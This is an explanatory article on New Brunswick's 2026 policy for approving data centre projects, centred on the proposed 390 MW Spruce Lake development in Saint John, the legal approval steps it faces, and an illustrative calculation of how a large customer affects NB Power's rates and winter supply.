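# New Brunswick's rules for data centre projects

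## The November 2026 policy and how it came about

The data centre development policy of New Brunswick, a province on Canada's Atlantic coast, sets requirements for every proposal to build a data centre there. Jean-Claude D'Amours, the minister of post-secondary education and training, announced it on 19 November 2026. It covers proposals already under review that day as well as later ones. D'Amours said the government "will say no to projects that don't meet our requirements" (Morgan, 2026, *New Brunswick’s new data centre policy allows communities to share opinions*).

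Kervin (2026), in *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*, counts five requirements. The first has the title "Ratepayer and electricity system impact", ratepayers being the existing customers of the provincial electric utility. Going by the account in EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Sets Power and Community Standards for Data Centers* (2026), a developer has to:

- show that the project benefits the electricity system and its customers, and keeps the supply reliable;
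- address its effects on greenhouse gas emissions, air, water, land and local infrastructure;
- show economic value, such as investment, jobs, workforce training, research, and work for local and First Nations businesses;
- show that the project is technically and financially sound;
- engage meaningfully with communities and First Nations (Indigenous peoples with their own governments) throughout the project's development, with binding agreements behind the commitments it makes to them.

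The requirements EconoTimes lists fall into the five areas the government set out in a September draft. Morgan reports that the government will approve a data centre only if the developer can show that it meets every requirement, so creating thousands of jobs would apparently not make up for failing the one on electricity. The policy does not yet have legislation written for it, and the amendments that would support it were still only plans on the day of the announcement.

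New Brunswick chose to apply the tests to projects already under review, which conflicts somewhat with one argument for having a policy. In The Canadian Press' *New Brunswick latest province with new rules for proposed data centre projects* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, welcomed the rules that New Brunswick and Alberta had released that week. He reasoned that a company building in a province without clear regulations risks having the rules change halfway through its project, and that a published policy removes this risk. That argument is persuasive for companies that have yet to apply, but the new policy changed the rules partway through the process for those whose proposals were already before officials.

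The best-known proposal in that position is a 390-megawatt data centre at Spruce Lake, in the city of Saint John. The project's opponents were not satisfied with the policy either. Global News' *New Brunswick latest province to bring in ground rules* (2026) reported that critics doubted the rules go far enough. According to EconoTimes, one complaint was that the policy sets no limit on size.

### Data centres, megawatts and NB Power

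A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere. Email, bank records and streamed films pass through data centres. The computers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a data centre also needs cooling equipment, which uses more electricity, water or both.

Many data centres are small. CHCO-TV, a community broadcaster in the southwest of the province, gives the example of Equinix's data centre on McIntosh Street in Saint John, which covers 3,320 square feet, about the size of a large house.

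Artificial intelligence makes data centres much bigger. To train a large AI model, a company runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusts billions of numerical settings, which can keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. The chips work best close together because they constantly exchange results. Once the model is trained, answering its users takes more chips of the same kind, at all hours. Each chip draws far more power than the processor in an ordinary office server and gives off correspondingly more heat. The industry calls the largest sites hyperscale data centres, and the ones now under discussion in Canada can draw hundreds of megawatts.

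Power demand is a better measure of a data centre's size than floor area. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and it measures the rate at which something uses or supplies electricity. A small electric space heater draws about a thousand watts, so 390 MW would run about 390,000 of them. The amount of energy used also depends on time, and one megawatt for one hour is one megawatt-hour (MWh). A 390 MW data centre running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use about 3.4 million MWh. Actual use would be lower because no data centre runs at its maximum all the time, but data centres come much closer to their maximum than households do because their computers run day and night.

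NB Power, New Brunswick's provincially owned electric utility, must have enough supply to meet peak demand, the highest load of the year. The peak comes on cold winter days, when people who heat with electricity turn up the heating. A data centre would normally be running on those days too.

NB Power's customers share the cost of its plants and lines through their bills, so a single very large customer affects all the others. If NB Power has to build a plant or buy expensive power to serve a data centre, and the data centre's payments do not cover the cost, the other customers make up the difference. A data centre that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover expenses that households would otherwise carry alone. Most of the argument over electricity in New Brunswick is about which of these two cases a given project falls into.

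### The Spruce Lake project

BetaKit's *Here’s how every Canadian province and territory is governing data centres* identifies the companies behind the Spruce Lake project as Beacon, from Calgary, and VoltaGrid, from Texas. Beacon appears as "Beacon AI Centers" in the first news reports, "Beacon Data Centers" in later ones, and "Beacon New Brunswick Inc." in the registry of the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, the federal body that reviews major projects. The registry entry describes a data centre and a natural gas power plant. The site is in an industrial park beside Lorneville, a rural community within the city limits of Saint John. EconoTimes, relaying Global News, gives an estimated cost of $6 billion. The project could be the first hyperscale data centre in Atlantic Canada, according to The Canadian Press' *New Brunswick data centre debate highlights cross-country tension over AI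 facilities* (2026).

The project would need 390 MW. NB Power's grid would supply 200 MW, according to *MP calls on New Brunswick to reject proposed AI data centre* (Ridder, 2026). The gas plant on the site would supply the other 190 MW, according to AllMind's *Saint John data centre wouldn't guzzle city water, companies say*, a digest of a report by the public broadcaster CBC.

This split exposes the project to two of the policy's tests. The half that comes from the grid could affect bills and winter supply. The half from the gas plant spares the grid but requires burning gas next to a residential area, and Leger (2026), in *Saint John data centre wouldn't guzzle city water, companies say*, found in the companies' filings that the plant would be among the top emitters of greenhouse gases in New Brunswick. Relying more on either source would ease one problem and worsen the other. Cooling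 water seemed a smaller concern, since the project would need relatively little according to the same filings.

Those filings are part of the province's environmental impact assessment, a review that certain types of project must pass before construction. The review was still open in the summer of 2026. Sarah Ratchford reported in *Broadview* that the Department of Environment and Local Government would make no decision until all the technical issues had been addressed, and that more public consultation would probably follow, in a form not yet settled. So the November policy came when the Spruce Lake project was already partway through its assessment.

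### From the open house to the moratorium motion

The public first heard of the project in October 2025. On 30 October, Leger (2025) reported in *Data centre proposed for Saint John industrial park* that Beacon and VoltaGrid would present it to residents on 5 November at an open house in the Lorneville Community Centre. By then, the companies were promising to try to mitigate its effects, and some residents were worried about what it would do to a rural residential area. Residents and The Narwhal, an environmental news outlet, used access-to-information law to obtain documents showing that provincial officials had been in talks about a data centre for the park well before Lorneville heard of one. The earlier talks became a separate grievance.

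The companies' plans fit the federal government's priority of building AI data centres across the country. The Narwhal found that Beacon had lobbied federal departments four times since early May 2026, presenting data centres as a support for "national priorities" and asking for government backing for the New Brunswick project. The province had no data centre policy of its own as it faced a developer seeking federal support and an alarmed community.

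The environmental filings, which Leger reported on in April 2026, gave opponents more specific grounds for objecting. In June, Megan Mitton, the Green Party member of the legislature for Tantramar, brought a motion for a moratorium. The motion called on Premier Susan Holt's Liberal government to stop the development of big data centres until it had passed legislation to ensure that they do not raise electricity prices, hurt communities or harm the environment, according to NB Media Co-op's *Holt government refuses data centre moratorium as activists rally against Lorneville project* (2026).

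Mitton spoke for 20 minutes and emphasized emissions. She told the legislature that the Spruce Lake gas plant would emit 750,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, making it the province's third-largest emitter after the Irving oil refinery and the coal-fired power station at Belledune. AllMind's digest gives 755,187 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Mitton also asked whether New Brunswick should have hyperscale data centres at all, and if so, how large they should be and where they should go. The motion was narrower and would have stopped development only until the legislature had acted. A government that wanted data centres could have voted for it and then drafted the law quickly.

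More than 100 opponents marched and chanted outside the building, according to CHCO-TV. Warktimes, a local news site, counted about 150. The march took place during the legislature's second-last sitting before the summer. Ratchford reports that the Liberals declined to hold a vote before the legislature adjourned, so no member had to go on record for or against a pause. Work on the Spruce Lake review continued.

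The government gave some ground over the summer, when it said it planned to limit the number of energy-intensive data centres in the province. As Davis pointed out in *Province is vague on data centre limits after calls for moratorium*, it did not say how many it would allow or how the limit would work. The limit would cover only future developments, so it offered nothing to the people who had marched about Lorneville. Unlike the five tests that followed in November, which would allow any number of projects that pass, a cap can exclude a good project because others were approved first. Successive approvals could still eventually shut out new projects under the tests, if each used up supply and made the electricity test harder for the next applicant, but that would be a side effect rather than a deliberate limit.

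### The draft policy and the consultation

On 1 September 2026 the government published a draft policy and asked for comments through an online form until 2 October. Ridder (2026), in *New Brunswick asks for public feedback on its plan for data centres*, reported the government's main assurances that the framework would prevent spikes in electricity costs and minimize the effect on the environment. The government also said the draft would contribute to the development of Canadian AI and to Canadian "data sovereignty", meaning the country's control over its own data.

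The draft favoured building data centres. D'Amours described its purpose as guiding their responsible development, and River Valley Sun's *Province seeks public input on creation of data centre policy* (2026) included a supporting statement from Kathryn Lockhart, executive director of the McKenna Institute, who argued that the province had the talent for an AI economy and now needed the infrastructure. The draft left out Mitton's question of whether to build hyperscale centres at all. She had also wanted legislation before development, but the government proposed to evaluate projects under a policy and to begin any changes to law during the 2026–27 session of the legislature.

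Some of the loudest responses during those weeks were about Spruce Lake rather than the draft. On 18 September Ridder reported on an open letter to Holt from John Williamson, a Conservative member of the federal Parliament, who asked the province to reject the project. Williamson argued that NB Power lacked the capacity to supply 200 MW and that nearby residents would pay higher rates. If he was right about rates, the project would have failed the draft's requirement on them.

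Four days after the comment period closed, Mitton complained that the government was pursuing data centre proposals before it had finished deciding how to approve them. She wanted it to disclose how many proposals there were and which communities they would affect (Ridder, 2026, *New Brunswick government must reveal plans for all AI data centres*). Her demand looked more justified two weeks later, when The Canadian Press reported that residents opposed to the Spruce Lake project said they had uncovered a proposal for a second, smaller data centre nearby.

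By the day of the November announcement, Mitton's question about numbers had been at least partly answered. EconoTimes, citing other outlets, reports that NB Power had confirmed 10 applications for up to 900 MW combined, and that the energy minister, René Legacy, had spoken of requests for about 950 MW. The two totals differ slightly, and they don't identify the communities, which Mitton had also asked for. The policy concerned more than the Spruce Lake project, since even 900 MW is more than four times what that project would take from the grid.

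The final policy came out just under seven weeks after the comment period ended. It kept the draft's five areas, but the requirements within them seem to have changed. The table compares River Valley Sun's account of the draft with EconoTimes' account of the final version.

| Area | Draft policy, September (River Valley Sun) | Policy, November (EconoTimes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A project pays the costs it creates and does not lead to higher rates | A project benefits the system and its customers and preserves reliable service |
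| Environment | The design minimises effects on water, land, local infrastructure and the environment | The developer addresses effects on greenhouse gas emissions, air, water, land and local infrastructure |
| Economy | Investment, jobs, training, innovation, openings for local and Indigenous businesses | Investment, jobs, training, research, openings for local and First Nations businesses |
| Soundness | The government gives priority to technically and financially sound projects with long-term benefits that fit provincial and national aims | The developer must show technical and financial soundness |
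| Communities | Meaningful engagement throughout, with measurable benefits a key consideration | Meaningful engagement throughout, with binding agreements to support commitments |

Both columns are journalists' accounts, so small differences in wording may mean nothing, but the change on electricity looks too large to be explained by paraphrase. A data centre that exactly covered its costs and left every power bill in the province unchanged would have satisfied the draft, but it would seem to fail the November version because it would bring existing customers no benefit. The November version also adds an explicit condition on reliability, which was Williamson's main worry about the Spruce Lake project. EconoTimes does not connect these changes to any particular comment, and the government may have had other reasons for them.

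Two other changes point towards a stricter policy. Under the draft, the government would favour technically and financially sound projects, whereas the final policy requires developers to show that their projects are sound. The draft also asked for engagement and measurable benefits without specifying what would hold developers to their promises. The final policy calls for binding agreements, although EconoTimes' account uses the word "should", which leaves room for exceptions. The environmental change is harder to interpret. The final version names greenhouse gases and air, which matters a good deal for a project with its own gas plant, but "address" is weaker than "minimise", and a developer could plausibly claim to have addressed emissions without intending to reduce them.

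The draft also barred government departments and agencies from giving data centres financial support or incentives, and from making land deals or asset transfers below fair market value, "unless authorized by government policy". This exception is wide because the government sets that policy itself. EconoTimes does not mention the rule in its account of the November version, but the story is short, so the omission is weak evidence that the government dropped the rule.

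## Which approvals a project needs, and what is law so far

The policy describes how the government intends to use its existing powers. Ministers and officials should follow it when they judge a project, but it creates no permit, offence or fine. A statute passed by the legislature can create all three, as can a regulation made by cabinet under a statute. A developer who breaks a statute or regulation can end up in court, and so can a minister who ignores one. Someone who complains only that a minister departed from a policy has a much weaker case, because judges generally treat policies as guidance that a government may change or set aside.

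New Brunswick's data centre policy resembles the early federal environmental review process before cabinet issued that process as a formal order. In the 1980s, critics complained that the federal process was only a policy with no firm basis in statute (Government of Canada, 1989). Others had argued for keeping it flexible because it was new and untried. Cabinet eventually issued the order, and the Federal Court ruled in a case about the Rafferty-Alameda dams in Saskatchewan that it was a regulation. Opponents of a project could then ask a judge to make ministers follow the order.

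New Brunswick law already bars utilities from extending their supply to any cryptocurrency mining business, which runs computers around the clock to earn digital currency. NB Power had earlier stopped connecting new large industrial customers because it worried about demand from mining. The cabinet of Blaine Higgs, then premier, endorsed that pause in an order of March 2022, according to The Electricity Forum's *N.B. Power hits pause on large new electricity customers during crypto review*. The Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick later made the ban on supplying miners law through Bill 10, *An Act to Amend the Electricity Act*, and it applies even if the minister supports a project. The law had no equivalent clause for data centres when the government announced its policy.

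### The three planned changes

The government plans to amend two statutes and one regulation. According to EconoTimes, the changes were at different stages on 19 November and none was in force. Its report gives no bill numbers, draft wording or size threshold. Five days later, Kervin described legislative changes that would give the province more control over electricity deals as still to come.

The amendments to the Electricity Act would give the government a role in reviewing and approving a data centre's power supply arrangements. On the day of the announcement, the government only intended to introduce the amendments, so there was apparently no bill yet.

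At present the government influences NB Power's contracts less directly. Bill 10 lets cabinet send the utility written directives that its board must take "into consideration", and the minister's latest mandate letter to NB Power counts as one. New Brunswick's *Electricity Act* (2013) has a similar rule for NB Power's holding company, whose board must run the business commercially while considering government policy. A board can consider a directive and still sign the contract, but this would be risky for the directors because only the Crown (the province as a legal entity) may hold voting shares in the holding company, and cabinet can dismiss the directors at will. A government that wanted to block a data centre could probably do so today by pressuring NB Power. The amendment would add a formal government decision, which the legislature could question and a court could review.

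The effect of the data centre amendment will depend largely on its wording. The cryptocurrency ban exempted any business that already had a supply contract when the ban came into force. If the amendment has a similar exemption, a developer could avoid the new rules by signing a supply contract before they take effect. The ban also applied to the province's municipal utilities, including the Power Commission of the City of Saint John. An amendment covering only NB Power's contracts would not apply to that utility's contracts, and Saint John has the best-known data centre proposal.

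The changes to the Local Governance Act would let local governments and rural districts assess whether a project suits their community and negotiate benefit agreements with the developer. The legislature had not passed them by 19 November. An earlier amendment, the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *An Act to Amend the Local Governance Act* (2026), received assent on 12 June, but it deals with municipalities that want to build and own clean energy plants and does not cover data centres.

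A power to assess a project may not include the power to stop it. Nick Tsergas, the founder of StopTheDataCentre.ca, questioned whether community opposition could stop a project at all, and the answer will depend on a text that the government had yet to turn into law. The Electricity Act also prevails over any other Act that conflicts with it. If a council found a data centre unsuitable but the government approved its power supply, the developer might argue that the supply approval overrides the council's decision. Alternatively, the developer might need both approvals. Careful drafting would settle which reading applies.

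The third change would require large data centre developments to register for an environmental impact assessment. It could be the quickest of the three to finish because it needs no vote in the legislature. Cabinet made the Government of New Brunswick's *Environmental Impact Assessment Regulation* (1987) under the Clean Environment Act and can amend it the same way.

The definition of "large" is still missing. When Ian Lee, the Progressive Conservative member of the legislature for the Lorneville area, supported the moratorium motion in June, he pointed to a bill that Maine lawmakers had passed to halt data centres of over 20 MW for 18 months, NB Media Co-op reported. A 20 MW threshold would probably cover most of the 10 applications now before NB Power, which average up to 90 MW each, while a 100 MW threshold could miss many of them. Any threshold also gives developers a reason to build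 just below it and expand later. The Government of New Brunswick's *Projects that must be registered under the EIA Regulation* refers companies that want to extend an existing facility to a separate departmental policy, and the new rule would need to work with that policy.

### The approvals in order

A large project normally starts with NB Power, which uses technical criteria to study whether the grid can carry the new load, what equipment the utility would have to add and how much that would cost. The study produces a finding and a price rather than a permit, so a developer has little to appeal, but a bad enough finding can end a project. NB Power can also turn customers away before studying their projects, as it did during the 2022 pause. Cabinet backed the utility then through an order filed with the Energy and Utilities Board, the independent regulator that reviews NB Power's rates and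 major projects.

Municipal councils decide through zoning how each piece of land may be used. They are guided by their municipal plans and are free to refuse a rezoning. Saint John's council unanimously approved the rezoning of the Spruce Lake site in June 2025, according to The North Star's *Residents resist proposed AI data centre gas plant near Saint John* (2026). The public first heard of a data centre there four months later. The city was not neutral, since it and the province had been working for years to expand the industrial park, as The Narwhal reported. Anyone who wants to overturn a rezoning has to seek judicial review, as a Lorneville residents' group has done. The judge considers whether the council acted lawfully and fairly, and leaves the merits of the project to the council.

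The planned changes to the Local Governance Act would have less effect at Spruce Lake because Saint John would gain a way to judge the data centre only after giving up its strongest means of refusing one. The city could still negotiate benefits, but with less leverage.

#### The provincial assessment

The Spruce Lake project is in the provincial EIA process because of its 190 MW gas plant. The Government of New Brunswick's *Schedule A*, the list of projects that must register, includes every power plant rated at 3 MW or more. It also covers power lines above 69,000 volts or longer than five kilometres, and most pipelines longer than five kilometres, so a large industrial site can require registration for several reasons.

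The planned regulatory change would therefore make little difference to whether the Spruce Lake project faces a review. It would matter more for a data centre that took all its power from the grid. Today, such a project might have to register a new transmission line but not the data centre itself.

Once a developer has registered a project, the minister of environment decides whether it needs a full assessment, according to INMS's summary of the rules, *Environmental Impact Assessment Regulation*. In practice, specialists from several departments question the developer first, sometimes over many rounds. The minister can let the project go ahead with conditions or order the full assessment. After a full assessment, cabinet makes the decision and can refuse the project. The criteria are environmental. Neither the developer nor the neighbours can appeal to an independent tribunal, so a challenge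 again means judicial review. The New Brunswick Department of Environment and Local Government's *A Guide to Environmental Impact Assessment in New Brunswick* (2018) carries a notice that it is for information only and does not replace the Act or the regulation.

Beacon and VoltaGrid registered their documents in April 2026, according to Leger's report. Ridder said on 6 October that the project was under regulatory review. The minister had apparently neither cleared it nor ordered a full assessment when the policy came out in November.

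#### The federal side

Ottawa assesses only certain projects. Regulations under the Impact Assessment Act list the types of physical activity that are designated (Government of Canada, 2021). The threshold for a gas plant is 200 MW, according to The North Star, so the Spruce Lake plant falls 10 MW short. The threshold covers only the electricity a plant can generate, not the further 200 MW the project would draw from the grid. The federal minister can still designate a project below the threshold if its effects on matters under federal authority, such as fish habitat, seem serious enough.

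The federal registry includes both projects under full assessment and projects for which the government is still deciding whether to require one, so this project's entry does not show that a full assessment is under way. EconoTimes mentions the listing but reports no federal decision.

A long separate federal review seems unlikely. In December 2025 New Brunswick and Canada signed an agreement meant to speed up assessments of major projects. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *New Brunswick and Canada sign co-operation agreement on environmental and impact assessment* (2025) presents it as a response to the country's economic challenges. If Ottawa did assess the project, it would look at effects within federal jurisdiction and whether they were in the public interest. It could refuse to approve the project, and the developer or the project's opponents could challenge the decision in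 the Federal Court.

#### The supply agreement and the permits

After the reviews, the developer still needs a contract for electricity. For now, the contract is between the developer and NB Power, which decides on commercial grounds and with government policy in mind, and can decline terms that do not suit it. The planned Electricity Act amendments would give the government a role at this step. For the Spruce Lake project, this step concerns only the 200 MW from the grid. The amendments might not apply to the gas plant's 190 MW, depending on whether "electricity supply arrangements" includes power that a developer's partner generates on the site. If it does not, a developer could reduce the government's role by generating more power on site.

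The last approvals are the most routine, and they come after the decision on whether to have the project at all. A gas plant needs a provincial air quality approval, work in wetlands needs a permit, and the buildings need permits from the city. Officials check these applications against technical standards and can refuse any that fail. If the plans meet the code and the zoning, though, a building inspector has no general power to reject a data centre as a bad idea.

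### How much the policy leaves to ministers

Mitton demands that legislation come first, and the argument for this is that a policy leaves too much to the ministers who apply it. Tsergas's complaint about the lack of a size limit is related, because a minister cannot easily avoid a limit by reinterpreting it.

The five requirements differ in how far anyone could check them. In EconoTimes' account none of them comes with a number.

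| Requirement | What an outsider could check | What ministers would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecast costs and payments; approved reliability standards | How large a benefit to customers is enough, and over how many years |
| Environment | Tonnes of emissions, volumes of water, area of land | Whether the developer has "addressed" the effects |
| Economy | Jobs, dollars invested, contracts with local firms | How much value justifies the project |
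| Soundness | Financing, equipment orders, the company's record | Whether the plan is credible |
| Communities | Whether a signed agreement exists | Whether engagement was "meaningful" |

The electricity requirement is the closest to a real test, because the Electricity Act already provides for reliability standards that the Energy and Utilities Board approves, and costs and payments can be measured in dollars. The environmental requirement has many measurable inputs but no threshold for passing, so two ministers could reach opposite conclusions about the same 755,187 tonnes of greenhouse gases without breaking the policy. The signed agreement is the easiest item to verify because it either exists or doesn't, but a weak agreement would count as well as a strong one.

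A developer that passed its EIA and was then refused on economic grounds could reasonably argue that nobody had the legal power to refuse it. A minister has to use a statutory power for the purposes of the statute. The environment minister's powers under the Clean Environment Act concern the environment, and it is doubtful that they extend to turning down a data centre because it would employ too few people. Canadian courts can also overturn a decision if a minister applied a policy mechanically without considering the particular case. NB Power could still decline to supply the electricity, which may be why the government chose the Electricity Act for its new approval role.

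D'Amours has promised that data centre projects that fail the province's requirements won't go ahead. That promise is strongest on the environment, where the law already provides for a review and lets the province refuse a project after it. On electricity, the government can influence decisions without a new statute because it owns the utility. The province has the least power to enforce its requirements on economic value and community engagement, at least until the amendments pass.

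A later cabinet could rewrite or withdraw the policy without a vote in the legislature. The next provincial election is due in 2028, and a large project can take longer than that to plan and build. A policy change would not cancel a signed benefit agreement, which would still bind both sides as a contract, or the conditions attached to an EIA approval, which would stay in force until someone lawfully changed them. It could affect projects still waiting for a decision, and a new cabinet could loosen the rules for them as easily as this one tightened them. Cabinet could also amend the EIA regulation without a vote in the legislature, but it would have to publish the change. To undo a statute, it would need to introduce a bill and defend it in the legislature.

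The government responds that its standards are high and that it will enforce them. In Morgan's report, D'Amours acknowledged that New Brunswickers have concerns and said "that is why we have set the bar high". When the government refused the moratorium in June, it argued that any project would have to undergo rigorous environmental, energy and financial reviews. This approach has some merit, because data centres differ a lot in size and power source, and a rigid rule might block a good project or let a clever developer design around it. But it depends on trusting the ministers who run the reviews, and the province has spent years promoting the industrial park where the largest known project would go.

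The planned amendments would be more useful if they set criteria for approving supply deals. For example, an Electricity Act clause that let the government approve a deal only after the Energy and Utilities Board had found that it would benefit ratepayers would limit what ministers could do. A clause that let ministers approve or reject deals as they saw fit would strengthen the government's legal basis for approving the Spruce Lake project as much as for refusing it.

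## Judging the effect on electricity bills and supply

According to EconoTimes, a project passes the policy's first test only if it benefits both the electricity system and its customers without making the supply less reliable. A project that reduced reliability would fail even if it made generous payments.

River Valley Sun reports that the draft sets two conditions on bills, that a data centre pay the costs it creates and that it not lead to higher rates. A project can meet the first and fail the second. For example, a data centre might pay for its own substation and buy power at the ordinary industrial rate, and so pay every cost that is easy to trace to it. But if its demand makes NB Power run its most expensive generators more often, the average cost of electricity rises and everyone's rates go up. Conversely, a customer on a discounted rate may pay less than its proportional share of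 the dams and power lines and still lower other people's bills, as long as its payments exceed the costs it adds.

The November version uses the result as the test instead, which is better but harder to apply. Someone has to forecast NB Power's costs with and without the data centre, then compare what other customers would pay. The forecast without the data centre is easy to get wrong. If officials assume that NB Power would build a new power plant anyway, the data centre gets the use of it almost free and the project looks like a bargain for ratepayers. The same project can look terrible if they assume that NB Power is building the plant because of the data centre.

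It also matters which customers benefit. Households and factories pay different rates, and a project could benefit customers overall while leaving one of these groups worse off.

### How a large customer affects other bills

NB Power has fixed costs, which stay about the same however much electricity it sells. They include interest on its debt and the upkeep of its dams, lines and nuclear station. It also has variable costs, mainly fuel and power from neighbouring utilities, which rise with every megawatt-hour. The Energy and Utilities Board sets rates so that the utility can recover both. For everyone else, the effect of a new customer comes down to a subtraction:

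*change in what other customers pay = costs the new customer adds − payments the new customer makes*

A negative result means lower bills.

Data centres have an advantage here because they use power year-round. NB Power needs enough plants and lines for the coldest days of winter, but much of that equipment is little used in June. By selling power to data centres in those months too, NB Power can spread its fixed costs over more sales, which lowers the fixed cost per megawatt-hour.

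The advantage shrinks or disappears if NB Power has no spare capacity in winter. Each additional megawatt of demand then needs another megawatt of generation, plus some reserve in case a plant breaks down. New plants usually cost more than the old ones did, and customers finished paying for many of the old ones years ago. NB Power's rates reflect the average cost of old and new plants. Even without a discount, a data centre that pays the average rate for power from a new plant pays less than it costs to serve, and other customers cover the difference.

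The Pembina Institute's *Federal data centre framework sets right direction* refers readers to the think tank's report on how hyperscale data centres could increase bills in Alberta. Generators there sell into a competitive market, so extra demand can raise the price fairly quickly. In New Brunswick, the increase would reach households more slowly, through the rates the Energy and Utilities Board approves.

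NB Power is also in a poor position to absorb a loss. The law sets it a goal of 80% debt to 20% equity (the share of the business it owns free of debt). In May 2025 the province dropped the 2029 deadline for reaching that goal. René Legacy, then the finance minister, called the deadline the biggest single factor behind potential double-digit rate increases, according to the Government of New Brunswick's *Actions taken to mitigate future electricity rate impacts* (2025). Removing the deadline eased the pressure on rates, but it also lets NB Power take longer to build equity. If NB Power built an expensive plant for a large customer that then didn't pay for it, other customers would probably cover most of the cost through their bills.

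### An illustrative 200 MW customer

The example below is an illustration, not a forecast for Spruce Lake. Its prices are round assumptions rather than NB Power's published rates.

Large industrial customers commonly pay a demand charge, based on their highest power draw during the month, and an energy charge, based on how much electricity they use. A 200 MW data centre that runs at 90% of its maximum on average uses 200 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 1,576,800 MWh a year. If the demand charge is $15 a month for each kilowatt (a thousandth of a megawatt) and the energy charge is $60 per MWh, the data centre pays about $95 million a year for energy and $36 million for demand, or $131 million in total.

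Assume too that each of those megawatt-hours costs NB Power $55 in fuel or purchases, or $87 million a year in total. New lines and a substation cost $100 million to build. If financing, maintaining and paying off equipment costs 10% of its price each year, the lines and substation add another $10 million a year.

In the first case, NB Power already has enough winter capacity. The data centre pays $131 million and adds $97 million in costs, leaving $34 million towards fixed costs that other customers would otherwise pay. If those customers buy 13 million MWh a year, they save about $2.60 per MWh. A house with electric heating that uses 15 MWh a year saves $39.

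If NB Power instead has no winter capacity to spare, it has to add 220 MW, enough for the data centre and a 10% reserve. At $2,500 per kilowatt, the new plant costs $550 million, or $55 million a year. The gain of $34 million becomes a loss of $21 million, and the same house pays $24 more.

In the last case, NB Power foresees the $21 million gap and negotiates a price that closes it, so the data centre costs other customers nothing while it is open. After five years it shuts, perhaps because its main tenant has found a cheaper site. NB Power no longer has to buy fuel for it, but the plant and the lines still cost $65 million a year, so the house pays $75 more a year. If the utility was paying off their $650 million price in equal instalments over 25 years, it still owes $520 million.

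| Millions of dollars a year | Spare winter capacity | New winter capacity | After an early departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from the data centre | 131 | 131 | 0 |
| Fuel and purchased power | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Lines and substation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New power plant | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Left for other customers | gain of 34 | loss of 21 | loss of 65 |
| Annual bill of a house using 15 MWh | $39 lower | $24 higher | $75 higher |

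The $75 is a worst case, because NB Power could use the plant to serve other growth, sell its power to neighbours or retire an older plant early. The province is growing, so NB Power would probably find some use for the plant. A power line that ends at an empty data centre would be harder to reuse.

The other results depend heavily on the assumptions. New capacity turns the gain into a loss once it costs more than about $154 per kilowatt a year, and the example uses $250. Each additional $10 per MWh in fuel costs adds about $16 million a year to NB Power's expenses. An average energy cost above about $76 per MWh would eliminate the gain even with plenty of spare capacity. A developer could therefore show a benefit and an opponent a loss, both using defensible numbers. The policy's test would be much more convincing if the government published the assumptions behind each result.

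### Contract terms that protect ratepayers

A utility can prevent most of these losses by writing a tougher contract.

The simplest protection against the cost of the lines is to make the developer pay for them before construction starts. In the example, this reduces the amount NB Power has to finance by $100 million. Deciding which equipment the developer should pay for is harder. A substation at the data centre's gate plainly qualifies, but NB Power might also have to strengthen a line 50 kilometres away to supply the data centre. If that line serves several towns, the developer could reasonably object to paying for all of the work.

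A minimum bill covers the risk that the data centre uses less power than it asked for, or closes. For a fixed number of years, the customer agrees to pay for most of the capacity it has reserved, whether it uses it or not. In the example, NB Power would still have $390 million to pay off at the end of a ten-year term. A 25-year term would remove that risk, but few companies would want to promise payments that far ahead in an industry whose equipment goes out of date in a few years.

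A minimum bill is only useful if the company can pay it. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, and the federal registry lists Beacon New Brunswick Inc. among the names for Spruce Lake. If a company like that signed the supply contract and then failed, NB Power might have no claim on the rest of the group. To cover this risk, the developer provides collateral, which can be a bank's letter of credit, a cash deposit or a guarantee from a richer parent company, and the utility draws on it if payments stop. In the example, NB Power would want about $520 million in collateral at the end of the fifth year to be fully protected.

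The fourth term is interruption at peak, which could save the most money. The customer agrees to cut its demand when NB Power asks, usually during a cold snap. If the data centre could reliably drop all 200 MW for the 100 hours of highest demand each winter, about 1% of the year, NB Power might not need the $550 million plant. A data centre can pause AI training and resume it later. Answering users' requests is harder to interrupt, although a company with several sites can send some of that work elsewhere.

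The gas plant at Spruce Lake does not automatically solve this. The project needs the plant's 190 MW for half of its computers, so giving up the grid's 200 MW would still mean shutting down the other half or running additional generators. CHCO-TV reported that the site would have 50 gas-fired engines. Losing one would hardly matter, but a problem with the gas supply could stop them all, and the developer might then want 390 MW from the grid instead of 200. The contract should specify whether NB Power must provide the extra power. If so, the developer should pay for that capacity all year, even if it never uses it.

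None of these terms appears in EconoTimes' account of the policy. The draft came closest by requiring a data centre to pay the costs it creates, which would at least cover the lines. The binding agreements in the November version support commitments to communities and First Nations, not payments to NB Power. NB Power can still negotiate all four terms, and the government could insist on them once it has a role in approving supply deals, which it plans to give itself through the Electricity Act. Putting them in the policy now would help. Developers who knew that collateral was compulsory would have no reason to spend months trying to avoid it, and the utility's negotiators would face less pressure to give it up to win a big investment.

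Beacon has made a related promise to the federal government. Lexpert's *Canada establishes responsible data centre development principles* lists it among the companies that have signed Ottawa's principles, along with Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. The federal minister, Evan Solomon, said that data centres "must protect ratepayers". The commitment is welcome, but it is too general to settle how much collateral NB Power should ask for or how long a minimum bill should last.

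### Winter supply and the pending requests

New Brunswick's electricity demand reaches roughly 3,000 MW at its winter peak and drops to around 1,500 MW on a summer morning. The Spruce Lake data centre would draw 200 MW from the grid, which is a little under 7% of the winter peak and about 13% of the summer morning demand.

The project would take a larger share of the province's annual generation than of its demand on a winter day. The province generated 13.9 million MWh in 2023, according to Canada Energy Regulator's *Renewable Energy in Canada*. A 200 MW customer running at full load all year would use 1.75 million MWh, or about 12.6% of that. A single nuclear station, Point Lepreau, supplied 34.2% of the 2023 total, so NB Power needs a good deal of reserve in case it stops on a cold day.

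The pending requests are even larger. NB Power puts the total at up to 900 MW and Legacy puts it at about 950 MW, each roughly 30% of the winter peak. If all those data centres ran at full power all year, they would use between 7.9 and 8.3 million MWh, or nearly 60% of the electricity the province generated in 2023.

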